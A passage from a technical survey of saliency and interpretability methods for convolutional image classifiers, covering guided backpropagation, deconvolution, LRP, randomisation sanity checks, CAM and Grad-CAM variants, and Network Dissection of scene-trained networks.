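$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,[w^{\top}y>0]\,\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

The class only affects which filters drop out in the first step, and any large random half of the filters gives about the same average. The formula returns every patch at the same overall strength, so the result resembles the photograph with its brightness evened out.

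For example, suppose a patch has two pixels, 0 on the left and 10 on the right, and four filters have the weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). Their outputs are 10, 10, −10 and −10, so the ReLU keeps the first two. If the signal coming back to each is 1, the two filters add up to (0, 2), a fainter copy of the patch. If the signals are 1 and −1, as they might be for the gradient map, the sum is (2, 0), which no longer matches the patch. Deconvolution without pooling ignores the ReLU pattern and adds all four filters, which gives (0, 0). With many random filters, both the gradient map and deconvolution without pooling give noise.

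Max pooling changes the result for deconvolution. In a random network about half of all activations are above zero, so nearly every pooling window contains at least one, and pooling keeps the largest. The switch therefore sends the signal back to a place where the filter matched the image, much as the ReLU pattern would. The switches are an imperfect substitute for that pattern because they also drop positive activations that weren't the largest in their window. Nie and colleagues suggest that this mismatch causes the texture-like patterns typical of deconvolution images. The mismatch probably gets worse in the late layers of a trained network, where many windows over the background contain only zeros.

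The recovery needs far fewer filters when the filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough for an error below 0.1. A fully connected network, which has no small filters, gave a worse picture even with 70,000 hidden units than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

Training makes the filters less random. Many first-layer filters in a trained network detect edges, for example, so plain patches get no response and disappear from the picture. Nie and colleagues conclude that deconvolution and guided backpropagation then recover part of the photograph, and that this part is the same for every class. The claim that it is the same for every class is the least secure step, because it relies on the weights of different units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer having nearly the same distribution, which they illustrate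 with two randomly chosen units. Two units can have the same distribution of weights and still apply them to different inputs, so the claim about trained networks depends mainly on experiments.

### Random weights, swapped scores and a panda

The results for random networks matched the prediction. In a network with 256 random filters and no pooling, guided backpropagation gave a recognisable picture of a tabby cat, while deconvolution and the gradient map gave noise. When Nie and colleagues added max pooling, the cat appeared in the deconvolution image too. In a VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation and deconvolution both reproduced the photograph in fine detail. Because this network was untrained, a clear picture is not evidence that a network has learned anything.

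One experiment measured the distance between the maps for two randomly chosen class scores on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. In both a trained VGG-16 and one with random weights, the gradient maps differed much more than the deconvolution or guided backpropagation images did. In the trained network, the deconvolution images differed slightly more than the guided backpropagation images.

They also changed a photograph of a panda by a tiny amount, calculated to mislead the network, so that VGG-16 classified it as "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the deconvolution and guided backpropagation images hardly changed and still showed a panda, with no sign of the error. This is only one image, but the failure matters because people often turn to such maps when a network has made a mistake.

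Another of their experiments shows which layers the picture depends on. They kept VGG-16's trained convolutional layers and gave the fully connected layers random weights. The network could no longer classify anything, yet guided backpropagation gave almost the same picture as before. Randomising only the first convolutional layer made the picture blurry.

The gradient map results seem to contradict Mahendran and Vedaldi, who saw little change in that map when they swapped the unit. Both findings may be right. Two gradient maps can cover the same house and still differ at almost every pixel, because gradients are noisy. A person comparing them sees the house in both, while a pixel-by-pixel distance includes the noise as well as any real difference between the classes.

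### How a long backward pass loses the class

Some other methods lose information about the class for a different reason. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a class score among the units of the layer below and repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. In one common version, a unit passes its share only to inputs that contributed positively. Each layer then acts as a matrix with no negative entries, and the backward pass is a product of these matrices.

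Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, prove that under mild conditions a long product of this kind approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form $C = c\,\gamma^{\top}$. For any starting vector $v$,

$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^{\top}v)$$

The bracket is a single number, so the result is always the same picture $c$, made brighter or darker. That difference usually disappears too, because people rescale the brightness before displaying a map.

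Suppose every layer has two units. The first passes 70% of its share to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second passes on 40% and 60%. Starting from "cat" (the first unit) or "dog" (the second) gives:

| Layers passed | Starting from "cat" | Starting from "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.575, 0.425 | 0.567, 0.433 |

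Each layer mixes the two shares and shrinks the difference between the maps to 30% of its previous size. Negative entries can prevent this, because one path can then subtract what another has added. In convolutional layers, distant positions have no inputs in common, so the mixing starts locally and spreads as the filters overlap.

This theorem does not cover deconvolution or guided backpropagation. Both apply a ReLU to the backward signal, so no fixed matrix describes a layer. For these methods, Sixt and colleagues instead cite the image-recovery argument. They did include both methods in their experiments, which compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class on 200 ImageNet photographs. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. The methods that lose class information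 scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

DeepLIFT was the only modified backward rule whose maps still depended on the class, apart from a version of LRP that keeps both signs. In networks made of ReLUs, max pooling and linear layers, that version amounts to multiplying the gradient by the input. DeepLIFT compares each activation with its value for a reference image, such as a blurred copy, and traces the differences back while letting positive and negative contributions affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT's maps also stopped depending on the class, which is good evidence that the negative values preserve the class information. Plain gradient maps, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients also keep this information, as do Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, and methods that work by covering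 parts of the image.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that the fault went unnoticed partly because standard test images usually show one kind of object. A map that highlights the only dog in a photograph looks right whether or not it depends on the class "dog". The fault would be easier to notice in a photograph of a bedroom with a bed, a lamp and a cabinet.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and redrew the map after each step. Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, took 17 steps. If a map shows what the network has learned, it should change as more of the weights are randomised.

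The gradient map and Grad-CAM passed the test because their pictures changed when the weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. In a network trained to estimate children's age from bone X-rays, guided backpropagation's pictures looked virtually the same before and after all the weights were randomised. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training.

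Adebayo and colleagues did not list deconvolution among the methods they tested, although later papers sometimes cite them for its failure. Sixt and colleagues did test it and found its images do not depend on the weights of the later layers. They also found a bug in the original code that kept the guided backpropagation images identical when the early layers were randomised. The failure is therefore real but smaller than the 2018 paper suggested, which fits the blurring that Nie and colleagues saw when they randomised the first layer.

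An integrated gradients map can pass or fail the test depending on how it is displayed. The outline of a bird remained visible after several steps because the method multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. The ranking of the pixels also stayed similar when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs, but when they included them, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately.

In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it.

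### Objections to the randomisation test

A map may stay the same because of the task used to test it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a good map of a trained network and a map of a random one could both show the digit. They therefore made images with two objects. In one experiment, they paired photographs from two groups of classes side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a network to name only the object from the first group. The gradient map and guided backpropagation both highlighted the espresso, while maps from the untrained network covered both halves.

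This is a fair objection to dismissing guided backpropagation altogether, but it doesn't show that the method can separate two classes within one network, because Yona and Greenfeld compared networks with different training. A network not trained to identify baboons can learn to suppress them in its convolutional layers. The ReLU pattern would then block the baboon for every class score, and guided backpropagation would correctly leave it out.

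The measures of similarity are also open to criticism, because they reward noise. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show this for SSIM, which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance near zero, so the factor is near zero too. A method that drew random dots each time would pass the test perfectly. Adebayo and colleagues' own calibration gave an average SSIM of 0.00027 between gradient maps and random noise. The gradient map's good result may therefore owe something to its noisiness.

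Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the later layers become random, because strong activations from the untouched layers still tend to dominate the output. If one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a randomly weighted unit, according to their theorem. Networks such as ResNet also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When they randomised a single layer in a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a map that stayed similar was accurate.

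They add that guided backpropagation does better than the gradient map in a test that blurs the highlighted regions and tracks the network's output. They conclude that randomisation can show whether a map depends on the weights at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the photograph before comparing, and randomises the network from the first layer upwards. This reduced the largest gap between methods from 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18. The gradient-based maps lost some of their advantage, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, but most of the gap remained, so noise that 50 copies can average out explains only a small part of it. The other version measures whether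 the map becomes more disordered once all the weights are random, instead of comparing maps.

These repairs have not replaced the original 2018 procedure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new transformer design and treats the low similarity between maps as evidence that they show what the model responds to. That conclusion goes too far because a low score shows only that the maps change with the weights, and noise would have scored just as low.

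### What a projection can still show

Apart from the randomisation test, experiments in intact trained networks also give evidence against reading a late-layer projection as a picture of one unit. Mahendran and Vedaldi swapped the units, and Nie and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues swapped the class scores. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation gave nearly the same picture each time. Noise would make the maps differ, so it can't explain their similarity.

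The pictures can show which parts of a photograph passed through the convolutional layers. In the espresso experiment, guided backpropagation distinguished a network that had learned to ignore baboons from one that had not. For a photograph of a bedroom, a picture that contains the bed but not the wallpaper suggests that the network's filters respond to the bed and ignore the wallpaper. It does not show that the "bedroom" unit depends on the bed, since the picture for the "canyon" unit would probably contain the same bed. Even for showing what passed through the layers, deconvolution is a weaker guide than guided backpropagation, because it was barely better than a fixed blob at finding the foreground.

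Deconvolution images are more informative about units in earlier layers, where the images depended more on the unit. Zeiler and Fergus found grass in the projections of one layer-5 feature map, but it is hard to tell whether the feature map responds to grass. It may well do so, but a projection also fades towards the edge of its receptive field, so one centred on grass might show mainly grass whichever unit it came from. Projecting a few other units from the same positions in the same nine photographs would help to settle this.

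## Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Deconvolution images are nearly the same for every class. Class activation mapping avoids this by stopping at the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps feed more directly into the class scores. Its maps change with the class, but they are only as fine as a late feature map, which has 14 by 14 cells or fewer in most of these networks.

### Summing feature maps with the class weights

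Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the method for networks that end in a particular way. After the last convolutional layer, global average pooling reduces each feature map to its average, and a single fully connected layer computes the class scores from those averages. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $Z$ the number of positions, and $w^c_k$ the weight that links map $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out a constant, the class score is

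$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

where $M^c$ is the class activation map. Its average is the class score, so each cell shows exactly how much that position of the last layer adds to the score or takes away.

Suppose the last layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. One responds to a bed in the top left corner and has a weight of 0.5 for "bedroom". The other responds to a kitchen counter along the bottom and has a weight of −0.25. The map is

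$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}-0.25\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\-0.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

and its average, 0.25, is the bedroom score. Most later versions then apply a ReLU, which leaves only the top left cell. The heat map now shows the bed but not the counter that counted against "bedroom", and its average has doubled to 0.5, so it no longer adds up to the score.

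AlexNet and VGG-16 have several fully connected layers, so Zhou and colleagues had to remove them, add a convolutional layer with 1,024 filters and retrain. This raised AlexNet's top-5 classification error from 19.5% to 26.3%, although adding two more convolutional layers reduced it to 20.9%. The error of GoogLeNet, a deeper network, rose from 11.3% to 13.2%.

To draw a box, Zhou and colleagues kept the part of the map above 20% of its maximum and enclosed the largest connected piece. With the modified GoogLeNet, the top-5 localisation error on ImageNet's validation images was 43.0%, compared with 50.6% for gradient maps from the ordinary GoogLeNet. On the test images it was 42.9%, or 37.1% with a more elaborate rule that chose several tight and loose boxes. A GoogLeNet trained with boxes had an error of only 26.7%. Zhou and colleagues describe 37.1% as close to the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained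 with boxes, but AlexNet is an older network.

In "Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization", replacing average pooling with max pooling raised the localisation error from 43.0% to 45.3%, while classification performance stayed about the same. The paper argues that a network can raise the maximum by finding one distinctive part of an object, but raises the average further by finding all of the distinctive parts.

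### Weights from gradients

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to rebuild the network. Instead of reading the weights off the last layer, they take the derivative of the class score with respect to every activation in a feature map and average these derivatives:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

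In a network that ends in global average pooling, the derivative of the class score with respect to feature map $k$ is $w_k^c/Z$ at every position, where $w_k^c$ is the map's weight for class $c$ and $Z$ is the number of positions. Grad-CAM therefore gives the same map as class activation mapping, apart from a constant factor that disappears when the brightness is rescaled. In other networks, Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and a backward pass through only the last few layers. It can start from any output that has a derivative, such as the score for a word in a caption.

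On VGG-16, Grad-CAM had a top-5 localisation error of 46.4% without retraining. The error was 45.1% for the retrained VGG of Zhou and colleagues and 51.5% for the gradient map. Grad-CAM therefore localises almost as accurately as the retrained network, and VGG-16 keeps its original classification accuracy.

### From one cell to an apparent outline

Suppose the 2 by 2 map in the bedroom example comes from a photograph 224 pixels wide. The one remaining cell corresponds to a square of 112 by 112 pixels. Software usually enlarges the map with bilinear interpolation, which puts each value at the centre of its cell and blends between neighbours. The colour therefore fades to zero 168 pixels from the left edge, at the centre of the next cell.

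At a threshold of 20%, the region is 146 pixels wide and high, and its bounding box fills 42% of the photograph. At 50%, the box fills 25%. The region has the same rounded corner at both thresholds, whether the cell responded to a bed, a lamp or a stain on the wallpaper. On a 14 by 14 grid, a single bright cell becomes a blob about 26 pixels wide at the 20% threshold. The shape of the smooth edge comes from the interpolation, but it is easy to mistake for a rough outline of the object.

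### How well the maps separate classes

Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with deconvolution using photographs that contained two kinds of object. They made a visualisation for one of the two and asked 43 online workers which one it was. The workers were right for 53.3% of the deconvolution images and 44.4% of the guided backpropagation images, about as good as guessing. Multiplying either kind of image by the Grad-CAM map raised the figure to 61.2%.

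This is an improvement, but the workers still chose the wrong object in almost two out of five cases. The experiment also tested only the combinations, not plain Grad-CAM heat maps. The combination with guided backpropagation failed the randomisation test.

Selvaraju and colleagues also compared the maps with the effect of covering patches of the image, using 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the network, which is true on this measure, but a correlation of 0.25 means that its maps still differ considerably from the patch results on which regions matter.

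In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still marked the right animals. They count this as robustness. It is also a reason to interpret the colours carefully, because each map spans the full range of brightness however low the class score is. A map for "canyon" can look as bright as a map for "bedroom", even if the network gives "canyon" a probability near zero.

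### The effect of averaging gradients

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, although a fully connected layer can weight the same activation differently at different positions. Suppose a feature map that responds to wood has an activation of 2 on both a headboard and a desk. The derivative of the bedroom score is 3 at the headboard and −1 at the desk. Grad-CAM averages these to 1 and marks both objects equally, even though the desk lowers the score.

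Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, pointed out this problem. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own derivative and only then adds up the feature maps. LayerCAM, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, does the same after setting negative derivatives to zero. For the wood example, the methods give:

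| Method | Weight at headboard | Weight at desk | Headboard in final map | Desk in final map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM, positive gradients only | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| HiResCAM | 3 | −1 | 6 | 0 |
| LayerCAM | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

HiResCAM and LayerCAM differ once several feature maps overlap, because LayerCAM, like deconvolution, discards negative contributions before they can cancel positive ones.

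LayerCAM is designed to get finer maps from earlier layers. A single weight per filter makes little sense there because an early filter may respond to edges across the whole image. As *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023) explains, LayerCAM weights each position separately, which makes it usable at shallow layers where most other CAM methods fail. Jiang and colleagues combine maps from several depths, using late layers for the rough location and early layers for the detail.

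Unlike the other variants, HiResCAM guarantees that the map before the ReLU adds up to the class score, apart from a constant, if the network has just one fully connected layer after its last convolution. The guarantee doesn't hold for networks with more fully connected layers, such as AlexNet and VGG-16. In networks that end in global average pooling, such as ResNet and DenseNet, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give identical maps at the last convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients does no harm there.

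Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on networks that they had modified to avoid global average pooling. On a ResNet-34 variant, the average intersection over union with the object masks was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM. Online workers also judged the Grad-CAM maps to be larger and more focused on the object for most classes. For sofas, 80% of the judgements favoured Grad-CAM on focus and 13% favoured HiResCAM. The Grad-CAM maps looked better even though, unlike the HiResCAM maps, they misrepresented how the network calculated the score. Highlighting more of an object helps localisation whether or not the network used the extra area.

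### Other ways of choosing the weights

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) addresses photographs that contain several objects of the same class. In the paper's example, three 80-cell feature maps each respond to a different instance and are active in 15, 4 and 2 cells respectively. If the derivative is 1 wherever a map is active, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smallest instance almost disappears. Grad-CAM++ keeps only positive derivatives and gives each one its own coefficient, which is supposed to make the three instances equally bright.

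Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, calculated the coefficients for 10,000 photographs with VGG-16 and found that nearly all were close to 1/2. A few were unstable, and one reached −1,398,101. They also found errors in the derivation, which treats the coefficients as constants although they depend on the activations. With a constant coefficient, the weights in the three-instance example would still have the ratio 15 to 4 to 2, so the correction would not happen. Any advantage Grad-CAM++ has over Grad-CAM probably comes from dropping the negative derivatives.

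*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) weights feature maps without using derivatives. It enlarges each map to the size of the photograph, uses it as a mask that darkens everything else, and runs the network again. The resulting class score determines the map's weight. Wang and colleagues had noticed that Grad-CAM's weights can be misleading. Of three feature maps for one photograph, the one with the largest weight marked an animal's head, but keeping only that region raised the class score least.

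Score-CAM needs a forward pass for every feature map, or 256 passes for AlexNet's fifth convolution. When Wang and colleagues kept only the half of each photograph that a method marked most strongly, the class probability fell by an average of 31.5% for Score-CAM and 47.8% for Grad-CAM. Score-CAM has an advantage in this comparison because its weights come from masking the photograph in much the same way.

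### Maps over regions the network cannot use

A more serious failure occurs when part of the image has no effect on the score. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network like VGG-16 and permanently set to zero the weights linking its classifier to the lower nine of the 14 rows in each final feature map. The upper rows' receptive fields extend downwards, so the network could still use some of the area below them, but the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect its answer. Its top-five accuracy was still 87.0%, compared with 90.4% without the restriction.

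They then made 100 test images by pasting together two photographs of the same kind of animal, one above the other, with the lower animal in the unusable strip. They measured the strength of the map in the strip (the square root of the summed squares) as a share of the whole map's strength. Grad-CAM scored 22.7%, Grad-CAM++ 28.8%, Score-CAM 19.9% and HiResCAM zero. A map with the same brightness everywhere would score 49%. A second set of 100 images, made with an image generator, gave similar results.

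The cause is again the single weight per feature map. If a map responds to both animals and the classifier uses only the upper animal, the weight still applies to both. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not test LayerCAM, but the derivative is zero in all nine disconnected rows, so LayerCAM's map from this layer would be blank there too.

HiResCAM's zero is less impressive given that the method left the lower 61% of the image blank, when only 24% of the image could not affect the output. It blanks every row of last-layer cells that is disconnected from the output, even where the pixels under those cells still affect the output through the cells above. Its map is exact for the last layer's cells but can be badly wrong for pixels.

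Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that, in a small network with random weights, Grad-CAM is positive on average over the unusable half of an image. This proof adds less than the experiment, because random weights make the sum at each position negative as often as positive, and the final ReLU sets negative values to zero, which makes the average of any such sum positive.

The experiment used a network with an artificial wall, so it shows that the failure can happen but doesn't measure how common it is. This mechanism can't cause the failure at the last layer of networks that end in global average pooling, because they weight every position of a feature map equally.

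### Evidence spread over several objects

One advantage of class activation maps for scenes is that they can mark several objects at once, such as a bed and a lamp. Zhou and colleagues tested them on 4,675 photographs with outlined objects, from ten SUN scene categories. They trained a simple classifier for each category on the averaged feature maps of an ImageNet network, then listed the objects that most often overlapped with the maps' bright regions. For categories such as dining room and bathroom, these objects were often typical of the scene.

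The brightest region in a class activation map can contribute less to the class score than a larger, dimmer one. Suppose a bed covers 15 cells that each contribute 0.3, a total of 4.5, and a lamp covers one cell that contributes 2. The lamp is brighter, but the bed contributes more than twice as much. A threshold at 20% of the maximum removes everything below 0.4, including the whole bed. If both objects had passed the threshold, keeping only the largest connected region would have removed the lamp instead. Both steps are reasonable for drawing a box around a dog, but they can remove much of the evidence for a room.

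*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on these methods and describes several proposed remedies. GFR-CAM splits the explanation into several maps so that the main object does not hide secondary ones. Finer-CAM explains the difference between two class scores. For scenes, it would explain why the network chose "bedroom" over "hotel room". A bed that supports both classes equally would drop out of the map, leaving whatever distinguishes the two. However, the reported gains are for bird species and car models, and they depend on choosing a comparison class that is a close competitor.

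Another method, CI-CAM, is meant to separate objects from the surroundings they usually appear in, such as ducks from water. This helps when the goal is to outline the duck. But in a network that classifies scenes, the water may be good evidence for "pond", so removing it would make the explanation worse.

### Use and criticism in 2025 and 2026

These methods are still widely used, and much of the work now goes beyond convolutional networks. Eshghi and colleagues cover versions for transformers and for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. With CLIP, the map depends on the wording of the prompt. Many researchers also use the maps as rough labels for training segmentation systems, where covering the whole object matters more than showing what the classifier used. *VR-FuseNet* (2025) applies LayerCAM to a classifier of diabetic eye disease, because the relevant areas of the retina can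 be too small for Grad-CAM's coarse maps.

The review's main complaint is that papers test their maps in incompatible ways, so it is hard to tell whether the newer methods are better. Different measures can give conflicting results even within one study. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* compared an ordinary ResNet-50 for brain scans with one trained to give consistent Grad-CAM maps when a scan was flipped or cropped. The extra training raised the share of the map inside the tumour from 11.2% to 18.0%. Of the scores on three faithfulness tests, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same.

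For pituitary tumours, both networks were right more than 94% of the time, but only about 3% to 5% of the heat map lay inside the tumour. Averaging gradients cannot explain this, because a standard ResNet-50 ends in global average pooling and the heat maps came from its last convolutional stage. The remaining explanations are that the classifier relied on other parts of the scan, or that cells in that stage over other tissue carried information about the tumour through their wide receptive fields. The heat map alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

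## Units that detect objects in networks trained on scenes

A class activation map adds up hundreds of feature maps, so it cannot show whether any one of them responds to a particular object, such as a bed. In their 2015 work on object detectors, Zhou and colleagues examined individual units. They compared two networks with the AlexNet architecture, one trained on 2.4 million Places photographs from 205 scene categories and the other on ImageNet.

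The object network and the scene network respond similarly in early layers and diverge with depth. Zhou and colleagues ran about 200,000 images through both, roughly half of them scenes and half single objects, and picked the 100 images with the strongest average activation in each layer. After the second pooling layer, object images from ImageNet made up 55% of the top 100 for the object network and 47% for the scene network. In the last hidden layer, they made up 78% and 24%.

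### Reducing scenes to a few objects

Zhou and colleagues ran their deletion experiment in two versions. In the first, they deleted regions that a program had drawn. In the second, they deleted the objects outlined in SUN and counted which ones remained when the network finally misnamed the scene:

| Scene | Objects remaining, and the share of reduced images that contained them |
|---|---|
| Bedroom | bed 87%, wall 28%, window 21% |
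| Art gallery | paintings 81%, pictures 58% |
| Amusement park | carousel 75%, ride 64%, roller coaster 50% |
| Bookstore | bookcase 96%, books 68%, shelves 67% |

The results for walls suggest that large objects do not remain simply because removing them changes so much of the picture. Walls often fill as much of a bedroom photograph as the bed does, but they remained in only 28% of the reduced images.

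### Receptive fields measured with small patches

In theory, an activation in AlexNet's last pooling layer can depend on a square 195 pixels wide. To find out how much of that square matters in practice, Zhou and colleagues did the following for each unit:

1. Select the images that activate the unit most strongly.
2. Make about 5,000 copies of each image, each with a random patch of 11 by 11 pixels in a different place. Neighbouring positions are three pixels apart.
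3. Run the copies through the network and record how much each patch changes the unit's activation. This gives a map of the pixels that matter.
4. Shift the maps so that the unit's strongest position is in the centre of each, and average them.

| Layer | Theoretical width, pixels | Measured width in the scene network, pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling 1 | 19 | 17.8 |
| Pooling 2 | 67 | 37.4 |
| Convolution 3 | 99 | 52.1 |
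| Convolution 4 | 131 | 60.0 |
| Pooling 5 | 195 | 72.0 |

The measured field in the last row has about a seventh of the area of the theoretical one. The object network's measured field was nearly the same width, at 70.3 pixels, so the difference from theory probably has little to do with the training images. A strong activation over a lamp is therefore more likely to come from the lamp or its immediate surroundings than the theoretical size suggests. But the method may underestimate the fields of units that respond to large surfaces, because an 11-pixel patch hides very little of a wall or the sky.

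### What people saw in the units

Zhou and colleagues then asked online workers to name what each unit responds to. For each unit, the workers saw the 60 images that activated it most, segmented to show the active region. They wrote down a common theme, assigned it to one of six groups ranging from simple colours to whole scenes, and marked the images that did not fit. The unit's precision is the share of images that fit the theme. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. One unit in the last pooling layer, labelled "lamps", had a precision of 84%, while another, labelled "shrubs", had 54%.

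The scene network had more units that responded to whole objects than the ImageNet network, although only the ImageNet network was trained on object labels. In the scene network, 15 units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. Each lamp unit responded most strongly to a different type of lamp. In the ImageNet network, 15 units responded to dogs.

Zhou and colleagues considered two explanations for which objects have units that detect them. A network might learn the objects it sees most often, or those that best distinguish one scene from another. To test the second explanation, they counted the scene categories for which each object was the most informative. The number of units per object correlated at 0.84 with this count and at 0.54 with the object's frequency in SUN. Walls are the most frequent object in SUN but have few units, while rare objects such as lighthouses and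 windmills have their own units. These results favour the second explanation, although a few objects with many units, especially buildings, could account for much of either correlation.

Of the 256 units in the last pooling layer, 115 did not detect an object. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these units may not have finished learning, or that they represent textures and parts. The labels for the other 141 rest on a narrow sample, the top 60 of 200,000 images (0.03%).

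Single units can be much better at indicating that an object is present than at tracing its shape. The bed unit's maps had an intersection over union of 24.6% with the beds in SUN, about what marking every pixel of a photograph would score if the bed filled a quarter of it. But the unit's average precision was 81.1%. Average precision is high when the strongest responses are mostly correct, even if they cover only part of the object. The billiard table unit had an average precision of 42.6% and an intersection over union of just 3.2%.

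### Network Dissection step by step

Hiring people to name units becomes impractical for networks with thousands of them. *Network Dissection* (2017) introduced an automatic method that compares each unit's feature map with object masks. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, describe it at greater length. The masks come from Broden, which merges several annotated collections, including ADE20K, and covers 1,197 concepts, among them colours, materials, parts, objects and scenes. The method labels a unit as follows:

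1. Run every Broden image through the network and collect the unit's activations at all positions.
2. Find the value that only 0.5% of these activations exceed, and use it as the unit's threshold.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image's annotations and keep the pixels above the threshold.
4. Compare this region with the masks for every concept, using the score below.
5. Give the unit the label of the highest-scoring concept, provided the score exceeds 0.04.

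For unit $k$ and concept $c$, the score is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

where $M_k(x)$ is the unit's region in image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ is the concept's mask. The sums run over all images with labels of the same type, so images in which the unit misses the object lower the score.

A score of 0.04 requires little overlap. If a unit's regions and an object's masks each cover 1,000 pixels, they need only 77 pixels in common to pass. But the unit's regions cover only about 0.5% of all pixels, so even a perfect unit would fail for some concepts. If an object covers 20% of the pixels, the best possible score is 0.5/20, or 0.025. Only concepts that cover between roughly 0.02% and 12.5% of the pixels can pass, which puts very large surfaces at a disadvantage.

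Online workers found 194 of the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer interpretable, and they identified 114 of those as detecting objects. They approved of the automatic labels for the layer's units 71% of the time, compared with 91% for labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

Networks trained on Places had detectors for more distinct concepts than those trained on ImageNet, and ResNet had more than any other design compared. Object detectors in AlexNet began to appear after about 10,000 training steps. One unit first detected roads and later detected cars. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on Places, a unit that had detected dogs came to detect horses, although 139 of the 256 units kept their concept.

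The labels also depend on the threshold and dataset the researcher chooses. At a looser threshold, a unit for paintings and another for horses both match "brown" best. A unit that responds to the corner of a room cannot get the right label, because the Broden dataset has no such concept.

### Switching units off

A unit's activations can overlap with beds in images without affecting the network's answer. To test the unit's effect, researchers set its output to zero and measure how much accuracy falls, a procedure called ablation.

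Early results cast doubt on the importance of units with a clear preference. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) measured class selectivity, which compares a unit's average activation for one class, $\mu_c$, with its average for all the others, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_c-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_c+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Highly selective units were no more important to overall accuracy than other units. In networks trained on the small CIFAR-10 images, they were less important (the correlation between selectivity and importance was −0.428), mostly because of the early layers.

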